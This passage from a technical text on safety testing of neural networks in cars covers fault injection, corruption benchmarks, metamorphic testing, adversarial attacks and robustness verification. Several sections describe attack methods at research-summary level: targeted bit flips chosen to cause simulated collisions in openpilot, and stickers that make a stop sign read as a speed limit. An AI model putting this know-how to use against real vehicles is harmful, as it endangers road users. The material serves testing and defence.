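where the sum runs over the parts of the chip. They estimated the raw rate at 20.49 FIT per megabit. The arithmetic circuits alone contributed between 0.002 and 2.45 FIT, depending on the network and format. Buffers, the on-chip memories that hold values for repeated use, could raise the total more than a hundredfold. Without protection, the example chip could exceed the ISO 26262 limit by orders of magnitude. This estimate is rough, because Li and colleagues had no access to the circuit designs and scaled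 an older chip to a newer manufacturing process by a simple factor. They also left out faults in the control logic.

Later rates are mostly low too. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, a 2025 retrospective by Li, Hari and colleagues, lists about 0.12% and 0.09% for two driving networks. For AlexNet, it lists 0.38% with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 0.8% with 8-bit integers. The experiments injected faults at different places in the system, so the AlexNet figures don't show that integers are worse.

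### How many faults are enough

A large network has far too many combinations of bit and image to test them all. Testers usually estimate the silent corruption rate *p* from a random sample. For a margin of error *ε*, the required number of injections is

*n* = *z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *ε*²

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The rate is unknown beforehand, so testers insert *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of one percentage point, *n* is 1.96² · 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or 9,604. At 99% confidence, *z* is 2.576 and *n* rises to about 16,600. *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks* (2024) reports a practical check on a small network with 1.9 million possible faults. A campaign of about 16,000 faults gave trustworthy results, but one with a margin of five points did not.

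Even a margin of error of one percentage point can be too coarse for a car. Suppose a chip keeps ten million 32-bit weights in memory without ECC. At Li and colleagues' raw rate, those 320 million bits have a combined fault rate of about 6,500 FIT. If 1% of the faults caused silent corruption, that would be 65 FIT, more than six times the entire ASIL D allowance of 10 FIT. To meet the allowance, the silent corruption rate would have to be below about 0.15%, and measuring a rate that small to within a tenth of its value takes roughly 256,000 injections.

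Random sampling also tends to miss rare critical bits. If 1,000 of the 320 million bits could each cause a dangerous output, the chance that 9,604 random injections hit any of them is about 3%. The campaign would probably find no failures, and that result would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 100,000 bits are critical.

Random sampling very rarely hits those 1,000 bits, which is fine for estimating a failure rate because particles very rarely hit them too. But an engineer who wants to know which bits to protect, or how a safety mechanism handles the worst faults, needs a more targeted search. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip would not pick them at random either.

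One solution is to sample each layer and bit position separately. This makes sure that the top exponent bit gets enough injections, but it multiplies their number. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduce it again by using the fact that a flip's effect depends on the stored value. For each layer and bit position, TreeFI divides the values into intervals in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. It then puts more injections into intervals that are common and whose outcome is hard to predict. The estimated failure rate is

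*p* = Σₖ *W*ₖ · *p*ₖ

where *W*ₖ is the share of values in interval *k* and *p*ₖ the failure rate measured there. If 90% of the values lie in an interval with no failures and 10% in one with a failure rate of 40%, the estimate is 4%.

Bires and colleagues checked TreeFI on ResNet8, a network small enough to inject all 9.4 million activation faults in their test. TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an established sampling method. TreeFI stayed within the target margin of one point and identified the same vulnerable bits and layers. They tested only single bit flips in 32-bit floating-point numbers, so the reductions in injections and time may differ for the 8-bit formats common in cars.

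BinFI, a tool from the group behind the accelerator study, searches for the critical bits. It assumes that if a bit flip changes the output, any flip that causes a larger error in the same value will change it too. It can therefore use binary search to find the boundary between harmless and critical bits. In their retrospective, Li and colleagues report that BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits.

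### Range supervision as a safety mechanism

Because the most dangerous bit flips create huge numbers, a simple check can catch most of them. In activation range supervision, engineers run fault-free images through the network and record the smallest and largest activation in each layer. In operation, the software compares every activation with these bounds. The upper bounds Geissler and colleagues recorded for the classifier ResNet-50 were between 1 and 45, so a value near 10³⁸ is easy to detect.

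Geissler and colleagues, most of them at Intel, tested the check on three classifiers. Without protection, flipping a single random weight bit caused silent corruption in 1.8% to 2.4% of cases, and at least 99.5% of those cases came from the top exponent bit. A random flip hits that bit one time in 32 on average, so roughly 57% to 77% of the flips that hit it changed the network's answer.

The check caught about 99% or more of the faults that would have caused silent corruption, whether they were in weights or activations. It also flagged some harmless faults, most often with activation faults in VGG-16, where its precision was 82%.

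Software can also repair the value instead of only raising an alarm. Ranger sets an excessive activation to the nearest bound, while Clipper sets it to zero. In tests that flipped one or ten sign or exponent bits per image, Clipper reduced silent corruption to about 1% or less. Ranger was much weaker against weight faults, probably because one corrupted weight affects activations across the whole image. Setting them all to the maximum leaves a strong false signal everywhere, while setting them to zero removes it.

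Geissler and colleagues also examined which mistakes remained, using traffic-camera pictures of pedestrians, bicycles, cars and other classes. They counted a mistake as critical if the network chose a less vulnerable class than the correct one, such as "background" instead of "pedestrian". With weight faults, the most common critical mistake was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and Clipper prevented more than 99% of these mistakes. With activation faults, the network often classified pedestrians as background, and Clipper prevented more than 91% of the most frequent critical mistakes.

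These results make range supervision a strong candidate for networks that use floating-point numbers, but several limits matter for a car:

- The bounds come from example images. No fault-free test image exceeded them in this study, but an unusual scene might, and the software would then alter correct activations. (Supervisors for unfamiliar inputs use some of the same signals deliberately.)
- A flipped weight remains in memory, so repeating the calculation does not help until the software reloads the weights.
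- A corrupted 8-bit weight stays within the normal range for weights, so its effects may be much harder to detect.
- Catching 99% of harmful bit flips is not the same as a diagnostic coverage of 99%. Diagnostic coverage concerns all the ways in which a hardware part can fail, including permanent faults and faults in control circuits, which the experiment did not inject.

### Choosing the bit and the moment

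The experiments so far examine only the network's output and don't show how the car would behave. A wrong path prediction for one image may have no effect if the next prediction is right, but a persistent error can steer the car out of its lane. Closed-loop simulation can distinguish these cases because each steering or braking action changes the next camera image.

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to look for the worst-case bit flips in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system whose network predicts the car's path and the position of the vehicle ahead. Its method, STAFI, chooses both which bits to flip and when to flip them.

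To choose which bits to flip, STAFI calculates the importance of each weight *w* as (*g* · *w*)², where the gradient *g* measures how sensitive the prediction error is to that weight. It keeps the 100 most important weights, tests bit flips in them on recorded drives, and selects the flip that shifts the predicted path furthest in a chosen direction, for example forward to cause unwanted acceleration. It then repeats the search for a second bit.

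STAFI injects a fault when the resulting action would be dangerous. One rule applies when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and the time gap (distance divided by speed) is below a limit such as 2.5 seconds. At the starting speed of 35 mph, the initial distance of 50 metres is a gap of 3.2 seconds, and the rule applies once the distance falls below 39 metres.

Zhao and colleagues simulated four situations: a curve, a slowing vehicle ahead, a stopped vehicle ahead and another car cutting in. They ran each situation 20 times with each of five types of fault, for a total of 400 runs.

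| Flipped bits | Moment | Following too closely | Leaving the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen by search | Chosen by rule | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random bit flips made almost no difference to the car, which confirms that a small random campaign reveals little about the worst faults. Which bits were flipped mattered far more than when they were flipped. However, the "random" moments were all between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and close to the vehicle ahead, so the comparison understates the effect of timing. Faults chosen to make the car steer right led to a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves a driver very little time to react.

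The comparison between random bits and bits chosen by the search is also not entirely fair, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random runs, while their search could also choose exponent bits. Some of the difference may therefore come from flips in exponent bits being more harmful, and not from the search for important weights.

They chose double flips because common ECC cannot correct two wrong bits in a word. It can detect them, though, and a car could respond by reloading the weights or handing control to the driver. The search as they describe it also does not require both flips to be in the same word, and ECC would correct two flips in different words. The results therefore apply mainly to systems without ECC or without a proper response to the errors it detects.

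The 61% side-collision rate describes runs in which two bits were selected because they were especially harmful, so it is not the probability that a bit flip causes a crash. Engineers can use such faults to test whether a safety mechanism copes with the worst cases, but they need random sampling to estimate a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment on a newer openpilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit numbers. The selected faults still caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs.

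### Faults in the computation and changes in the input

Some fault-injection studies leave the network alone and corrupt its inputs. In that case the network calculates correctly, but from wrong data. The two kinds of test can produce the same crash and require different remedies, so a test report should keep them apart:

| What the tester changes | Does the network calculate correctly? | What the result is evidence about |
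|---|---|---|
| A bit in a weight or activation | No | Tolerance of faults in the chip |
| A bit in a sensor reading | Yes, from a faulty reading | Tolerance of sensor faults, and what a monitor has to catch |
| Weather, noise or adversarial changes in an image | Yes, from an altered image | Robustness |

*FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that distinguishes sensor faults from computing faults. The bench connects driving software running on real computing hardware to a simulator. It simulates sensor faults by delaying sensor data or changing a sensor's recorded position and angle, as if the sensor had been knocked out of alignment. It injects computing faults by using separate tools to flip bits in the registers of the main processor and the graphics processor.

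The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues is harder to classify because they call it robustness testing but carry it out with fault injection experiments. The network estimates how full an electric car's battery is from voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging and, in the worst case, cause the battery to overheat uncontrollably. Skoglund and colleagues fixed one bit of an input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge cycle and compared the resulting estimates with those from the original data.

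The inputs were 64-bit floating-point numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. Most of the exponent bits in such numbers are already 1, so fixing them at 1 changed nothing, while fixing them at 0 reduced the reading to almost zero and caused large errors. Fixing the lowest exponent bit at 1 doubles any value between 0.5 and 1. Faults in the mantissa had less effect in the lower bits.

Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the estimate and faults in the temperature the smallest, even though fixing bits at 0 had changed the temperature data the most. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the size of an input error how much it will affect the network.

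This is fault injection because its cause, a stuck signal, is a malfunction under ISO 26262, but it measures robustness because the network's own arithmetic and memory remain intact. The results therefore don't show how a flipped weight would affect the network. They are also limited evidence about real sensors, which rarely deliver scaled 64-bit numbers. The injected faults more closely resemble a memory fault after the readings have been converted. Skoglund and colleagues propose a conventional monitor that blocks dangerous estimates, but they left testing it for future work. A fault injection campaign under ISO 26262 would concentrate on that monitor.

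### Damaging a network to test the tests

Mutation testing also uses deliberately damaged networks, but to judge the test set. Testers create many damaged copies, called mutants, by changing weights, removing a layer or retraining with some images mislabelled. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests expose. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary images exposed about 44% of the mutants.

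The score is harder to interpret than for a conventional program. Even without injected faults, two networks trained on the same data give different outputs for some images, so testers have to separate the effects of a fault from ordinary variation, for instance by training several copies of each version. A high score shows that the tests detect the kinds of faults the testers chose, but it is less clear that these faults resemble the mistakes developers make.

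### The fault-free network as the standard

A fault injection campaign needs no labels, because the output of the fault-free network serves as the correct answer. This makes large campaigns practical, but it also means they cannot reveal mistakes that the network makes without an injected fault. If a pedestrian detector misses a man in a dark coat both with and without a flipped bit, the tester records a masked fault. Geissler and colleagues avoided such cases by counting only images that the fault-free network classified correctly.

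A low silent corruption rate is good evidence that the injected kinds of hardware fault seldom change the network's output, provided the campaign used realistic faults and enough of them. The rate does not measure how well the network detects people, which requires tests with labelled images. A detector that output "no person" for every image could have a very low rate, because hardly any fault would change its output.

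## Robustness testing and robustness proofs

Robustness is the degree to which a network's output stays correct or unchanged when its input is altered in a specified way. The weights and the chip stay intact, unlike when a bit is flipped. A detector that finds a woman at a crossing should still find her if the picture is slightly darker or the camera sensor adds some noise. Testers can try a list of changes, search for the most harmful change, or try to prove that no harmful change exists.

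### Unchanged is not the same as correct

Let *F*(*x*) be the network's answer for an image *x*, which is a long list of colour values between 0 and 1. The network is **locally robust** at *x* within distance *ε* if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*

The double bars stand for a distance measure, which the developer has to choose. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) list the common choices in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, L₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L₀ is the number of values that change. If a tester raises 100 values by 0.1 each, the L∞ distance is 0.1, the L₂ distance is 1 and the L₀ distance is 100. Faint noise over the whole image has a small L∞ distance, and a few dead pixels have a small L₀ distance.

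Huang and colleagues also define a targeted version, which requires that no allowed change leads to one particular answer. This suits a pedestrian detector, because mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist does much less harm than mistaking her for background.

Neither definition requires the network's output to be correct. A network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust for any *ε*, just as it would do very well in fault injection. Developers therefore need to count the images for which the network is both correct and robust. Suppose a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and is robust at 8,300 images, including 300 that it misclassifies. It is robust at 83% of the images, but both correct and robust at only 80%. The 300 robust mistakes are especially worrying in a car because the small differences between one frame and the next are unlikely to correct them.

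Developers also can't require a network to be locally robust at every possible image. A tester could turn any image into any other in steps smaller than *ε*, so the network would have to give every image the same answer. Every robustness result therefore depends on which images are chosen.

ISO 26262 uses "robustness" in a different sense. For software, its vocabulary describes robustness as the ability to respond to abnormal inputs and conditions, and its unit design principles give implausible values and division by zero as examples of what to guard against. A tester might send the braking logic a negative time to collision, which it should reject. A photograph taken in mist, however, is a valid input that the detector has to interpret. The inference code should handle a truncated image file without crashing, but passing that test is no evidence that the network detects people in mist.

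### Corruption tests

In a corruption test, the tester damages labelled images at graded strengths and measures how much performance drops. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied this test to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The types are grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as image compression.

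Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) designed a larger set for *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*. The detectors they tested place objects in three-dimensional space using cameras, lidar (a laser scanner that returns a cloud of distance points) or both. Their 27 types again have five severities:

- Four weather types: snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight. Physical models calculate how snow, rain and fog scatter the laser points, while ordinary image effects alter the camera pictures.
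- Ten sensor types, including several kinds of noise, missing laser points and a reduced field of view.
- Three motion types: motion blur, fast-moving objects, and errors in correcting the laser points for the car's own movement.
- Eight object types, such as stretched or rotated objects and missing laser points on an object.
- Two alignment types, in which camera and lidar no longer agree in position or time. To simulate a delay, the software repeats one sensor's previous reading.

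They applied all 27 to the nuScenes driving dataset and 24 to the older KITTI dataset, and called the results nuScenes-C and KITTI-C. If AP(*c*, *s*) is a detector's average precision under corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *C* is the set of corruptions, the corrupted score is

AP_cor = (1/|*C*|) · Σ_c (1/5) · Σ_s AP(*c*, *s*)

and the relative corruption error is

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) ÷ AP_clean

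The table shows the mean average precision, in per cent over ten object classes, of five of the ten detectors on nuScenes-C. The RCE column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Detector | Sensor | Clean | Corrupted | RCE | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 23.9 | 10.3 | 57% | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 41.7 | 22.8 | 45% | 5.7 | 32.8 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 27.7 | 23.4 | 15% | 27.6 | 24.5 |
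| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 49.8 | 16% | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| BEVFusion | Both | 68.5 | 61.0 | 11% | 62.8 | 54.1 |

Performance dropped far more for the camera-only detectors than for the others, and simulated snow made them almost useless. The car in the running example has only a windscreen camera, so its detector belongs to this weakest group. However, the averages for different sensors are not strictly comparable, because each detector was tested only on the corruptions that affect its sensors.

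The relative error can also be misleading, because a detector with a low clean score has less room to drop. PointPillars has a slightly lower RCE than CenterPoint, but CenterPoint's corrupted score is far above PointPillars' clean score.

An average over all corruptions can hide a severe weakness. BEVFusion's RCE is only 11%, but its score fell from 68.5% to 27.2% when the lidar lost part of its field of view. TransFusion, another detector that uses both sensors, dropped from 66.4% to 9.0% when the correction for the car's movement was slightly wrong. The formula also gives each corruption the same weight, however often cars encounter it.

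Combining sensors helps most when only one of them is disturbed. On KITTI-C, noise in the lidar points lowered the lidar detector PV-RCNN's score for cars at moderate difficulty from 84.4% to 65.1%. Focals Conv, which also uses the camera, fell only from 85.9% to 82.1%. In simulated snow, which affects both sensors, PV-RCNN scored 52.4% and Focals Conv 34.8%. A safety argument that relies on two sensors as backups for each other therefore needs tests that disturb both at once.

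The training data matter too. Snow and rain lowered every detector's score on KITTI-C by more than 35%, but barely affected the lidar detectors on nuScenes-C. Dong and colleagues suspect this is because the nuScenes data already contain bad weather such as rain. They also tried several ways of altering the training data to make detectors more robust, with little success.

Later work has kept the approach. *MultiCorrupt* (2024) is another set of corruptions for nuScenes, aimed at detectors that combine lidar and camera. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) still uses the 27 corruptions of KITTI-C and nuScenes-C to compare robustness. Using the same tests for years makes results comparable, but it also gives developers time to tune their networks to a published list. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* warned at the start that developers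 should not train on the corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network copes with corruptions it has never seen.

### Simulated and real bad weather

Corruption tests can be run without waiting for real fog, but they are useful to a car maker only if simulated fog affects a detector much as real fog does. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They used networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, for example as road, car or person. They tested each network on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

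They then calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the two sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores lie on a rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All ACDC conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

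Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats this argument, also with Cityscapes and ACDC. The conclusion is reasonable for choosing the more promising of several networks, but too optimistic for a car maker, because the relationship was weakest for night and fog, which are among the conditions in which a pedestrian detector matters most. The weak result for night is to be expected, since the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. It is more surprising that simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did.

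A high correlation also only means that networks which do well on one set tend to do well on the other; their scores on the two sets can differ. If every network's score fell twice as much in real snow as in simulated snow, the correlation could still be perfect, but a requirement based on the simulated score would be too lenient.

Dong and colleagues report that their detectors' results in simulated weather were consistent with results on real data, which gives some support to the physical lidar models. But they also point out that such comparisons are difficult because researchers usually collect bad-weather data in other cities with other vehicles and sensors, so a lower score may have little to do with the weather.

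Severity levels have a similar problem, because a program setting such as "fog, severity 3" doesn't correspond to a visibility in metres. Agnihotri and colleagues chose severity 3 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. A developer who has to show that the detector works at a visibility of 100 metres needs at least some real measurements to find the matching level. Agnihotri and colleagues also found that a network's worst score among the 15 corruptions predicted its real-world performance slightly better than its average score did, which is a useful hint for setting requirements.

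### Metamorphic testing

Corruption benchmarks need labels, which are expensive. Metamorphic testing can work without labels by checking how two outputs relate to each other. The tester changes an image in a way that should not affect the output and treats any difference as a possible fault. If adding light rain makes a detector miss a person it found in the dry image, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing where the people are. Other changes should alter the output predictably. For example, mirroring the image should mirror the bounding boxes.

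*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) was an early example of robustness testing for cars. It tested networks that predicted the steering angle from a windscreen camera, taken from a public competition run by the training company Udacity. The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of the images, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated them, and added blur, fog and rain. They used neuron coverage to guide which changes they made, although the later experiments described above cast doubt on its value.

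A steering angle will rarely stay exactly the same, so DeepTest allows some deviation. If *θ*ᵢ is the human driver's angle for image *i* and *θ*ᵢ′ is the network's angle for the altered image, the test passes if

(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ᵢ′)² ≤ *λ* · MSE

where MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images. If the MSE is 4 square degrees and the tester sets *λ* to 5, the altered image may produce an error of up to √20, or about 4.5 degrees. With a small *λ*, the tester gets many false alarms, and with a large one, real faults pass. DeepTest found thousands of violations in three of the best networks from the competition.

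Some violations are not mistakes by the network. Fog dense enough to hide the road removes the information the network needs, and a rotated picture might call for a slightly different steering angle. Someone has to decide how large each change can be before a human driver would also respond differently. Huang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires that a person give the same answer for the original and the altered input. One of their examples is a driving network that turned left instead of right after researchers added rain to the picture.

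For the pedestrian detector, a team could run metamorphic tests on thousands of hours of unlabelled video. A sensible rule would be that the detector must find every person it found in the original image in the altered image too, in nearly the same place and with a score above 0.5. As with back-to-back comparison, the test can't reveal people whom the detector misses in both images.

### Searching for the most harmful change

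Random noise is rarely the worst thing that can happen to an image. An **adversarial attack** uses the network's own weights to calculate which small change does the most damage. The simplest version takes a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(gradient of the error at *x*)

Each colour value moves up or down by *ε*, whichever increases the error. Projected gradient descent, the attack used in many of the coverage experiments, takes repeated, smaller steps and keeps the result within *ε* of the original.

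Tiny changes to an image can be enough to change a network's output because their effects add up. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 224 · 224 · 3 = 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and the average size of a weight is 0.001. If every value shifts by one grey level (1/255) in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 · 0.001 ÷ 255, or about 0.59. Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because most of the increases and decreases would cancel out. Real networks aren't weighted sums, but they often behave similarly when the input changes only slightly.

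Some attacks change very little of the image. In one example from Huang and colleagues, changing a single pixel made a network classify a green traffic light as red.

An attacker needs access to the camera's data to change pixels directly, but printed patterns can also fool a network. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern calculated to work at different distances and angles. The network read the sign as a speed limit of 45 in all the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. These figures don't apply to a complete driving system with tracking and a map, because the network only classified cropped pictures of signs and the attackers knew its weights. The experiment does show that an adversarial pattern can still work when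 it is printed and filmed by a real camera from changing distances.

Searching for adversarial inputs is useful for safety because it finds weak spots quickly, even though few pedestrians will wear an adversarial pattern and a safety engineer could reasonably treat deliberate attacks as a security problem. If the detector misses a child after a change of one grey level, ordinary sensor noise might have a similar effect, and the team should at least check.

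A successful attack produces a concrete image on which the network fails. Finding no such image is much weaker evidence, because the search may have missed the images that cause failures. Huang and colleagues therefore don't accept attacks as direct evidence for certification.

### Proving that no harmful change exists

A verifier tries to determine whether a property holds for every image within distance *ε* of a given image, since there are far too many to test. An exact verifier translates the network into constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that violates the property. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-hard, so the worst-case running time is likely to grow exponentially with the size of the network.

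Faster verifiers calculate bounds instead. The small network from the section on structural coverage shows how this works:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Take the input (1, 1) with *ε* = 0.5, and suppose the output must stay below 1.5. Each input can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Each hidden neuron then lies between 0 and 1, and the output lies between 0 and 2. The property holds, since the true maximum is 1, but the upper bound of 2 is too loose to prove it. The bound is loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at the same time, when only one of them can be positive.

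The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, *h*₂ is 0 and the output is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, *h*₁ is 0 and the output is again at most 1. Together, they prove the property. This method, called branch and bound, works well when only a few neurons have an uncertain sign. With 50 such neurons there could be 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion.

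Another kind of bound uses the **Lipschitz constant** *L*, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. If the input changes by at most *ε*, a score of 0.7 can't fall below 0.7 − *L* · *ε*. If *L* is 20 and the detection threshold is 0.5, the detection is safe up to *ε* = 0.01. For a large network, it is hard to calculate a value of *L* that is low enough to be useful.

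Research groups compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) summarise one round in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools worked on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines fast bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It obtained these results, among others:

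| Task | Parameters | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | about 70,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

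A network's size alone doesn't determine whether a proof succeeds. The tool settled all 18 problems for VGG-16, the largest network, but left open more than a third of those for transformers with about 70,000 parameters, a type of network whose calculations are harder to bound. The amount of change allowed also matters, and in the VGG-16 problems it ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. The organisers of several problem sets had removed the easiest problems, so the shares settled don't describe typical images.

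In the traffic-sign results, high accuracy did not mean robustness. One of the three networks classified 96% of German test signs correctly, but the tool found a change that led to a wrong answer in 43 of the 45 problems and proved none of the 45 robust. The result may not hold for other traffic-sign networks, because the problems came from only nine images and these networks use weights of +1 and −1 to save memory.

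One set of problems resembled the task of a pedestrian detector. It used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLOv2, and the property to prove was that at least one box would still identify the same object with a high enough score. α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of the 72 problems. But the images measured 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, while a camera image of 1920 by 1080 pixels has more than six million.

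Most of these proofs concern small changes to individual pixels, which are not what a driver would call a change in the scene. Two sets tried something more realistic:

- In one, the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 94 of 100 such problems, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.
- In another, a second network draws pictures of a car at a given distance, and the verifier checks whether the estimated distance stays within limits. Only five numbers control the picture, so three tools could settle all 21 problems even though some of the networks had tens of millions of parameters. The proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw.

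Verifiers can contain bugs. In one set of 50 problems, each had a counterexample designed to be difficult for ordinary attacks to find, yet one tool reported proofs for 12 of them and another for 18. The set was designed by the team behind α,β-CROWN, which reported no false proofs on it. In another set, NNV, which can fall back on a method with only probabilistic guarantees, reported 190 proofs, and 19 of them were wrong once the organisers allowed for tiny rounding errors. The organisers usually notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a car maker would be wise to use at least two independent verifiers.

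Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A proof for the original network also doesn't automatically apply to the 8-bit copy in the car.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides guarantees for networks that are too large for a verifier. It treats the network as a black box and runs it on many copies of the image, adding different random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. It then returns the network's most frequent answer.

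Let *p*_A be the probability that the network chooses the winning class for a noisy copy, and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the vote can't change for any image within the L₂ distance

*R* = (*σ*/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326.

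The formula for *R* comes from the worst-case effect of shifting the image. If the image moves by a distance *r*, the distributions of noisy copies around the old and new images still overlap, so *p*_A can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − *r*/*σ*) and *p*_B can rise no higher than Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + *r*/*σ*). The winning class cannot change until these two bounds are equal, which happens at *r* = *R*.

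With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 · (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16. At a distance of 1, the winning class would still have at least 63% of the votes and the runner-up at most 37%.

An L₂ radius of 1.16 is small for an image with values between 0 and 1, because L₂ adds up the changes over the whole image. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change equally, each may change by at most 1.16 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.003. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover making the whole picture one grey level brighter. It also doesn't cover turning one black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 each, for a distance of √3, or about 1.73.

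To get the guarantee, the network has to recognise people through noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, half of the full brightness range, which usually makes it less accurate on clear pictures. The software also has to estimate *p*_A from samples, because its true value is unknown. To claim with 99.9% confidence that *p*_A is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies that all produce the same answer. At thirty images a second, that would be more than 20,000 runs of the network per second. The car could use fewer copies if it didn't calculate the radius while driving, but it would still have to use the vote over noisy copies, because the guarantee doesn't apply to the original network.

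### What a robustness result covers

A robustness result covers only the image changes that were tested or included in the proof. A detector that withstands fog, blur and noise may still fail when low sun reflects off a wet road, and a proof for pixel changes of one grey level is no evidence that the detector withstands fog. The car's intended operating conditions determine which weather to include.

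The result also applies only around the tested images. Suppose a tall edge in a 224 by 224 image, such as the side of a building, shifts by one pixel between two frames. If this changes 200 pixels by 0.5 in each of their three colours, the L₂ distance is 0.5 · √600, or about 12. That is ten times the radius in the smoothing example, so a guarantee for one frame wouldn't cover the next. The team can draw conclusions about traffic in general only by treating the tested images as a sample. If the network is right and provably robust on 800 of 1,000 randomly chosen images, the share among similar images is probably between 77.5% and 82.5%, but the proof doesn't make the sample more representative.

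Ullrich and colleagues don't expect formal safety proofs for complex driving systems at this stage. They also question whether a general proof is a sensible goal for systems built to learn relationships that nobody can write down. Proofs of narrow properties remain useful, for instance to show that a small network in the braking logic never requests acceleration when an obstacle is close.

Robustness matters only if the original answer was right, so a useful requirement would combine robustness with correctness. For example, the detector could be required to find the person in both the original and every altered version, up to a stated severity, for 90% of the labelled images with a person within 40 metres. A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" would score 0% on that requirement.

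## Out-of-distribution detection

Robustness tests alter existing images in ways the developers thought of. On the road, a car also encounters things that were not in the training images, such as an escaped zoo animal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing such inputs while the car is driving, so that the software can ignore the network's output or rely on it less.

### New objects and new conditions

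An OOD input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, describe the inputs after deployment as a mixture

*D* = (1 − π) · *D*_in + π · *D*_out

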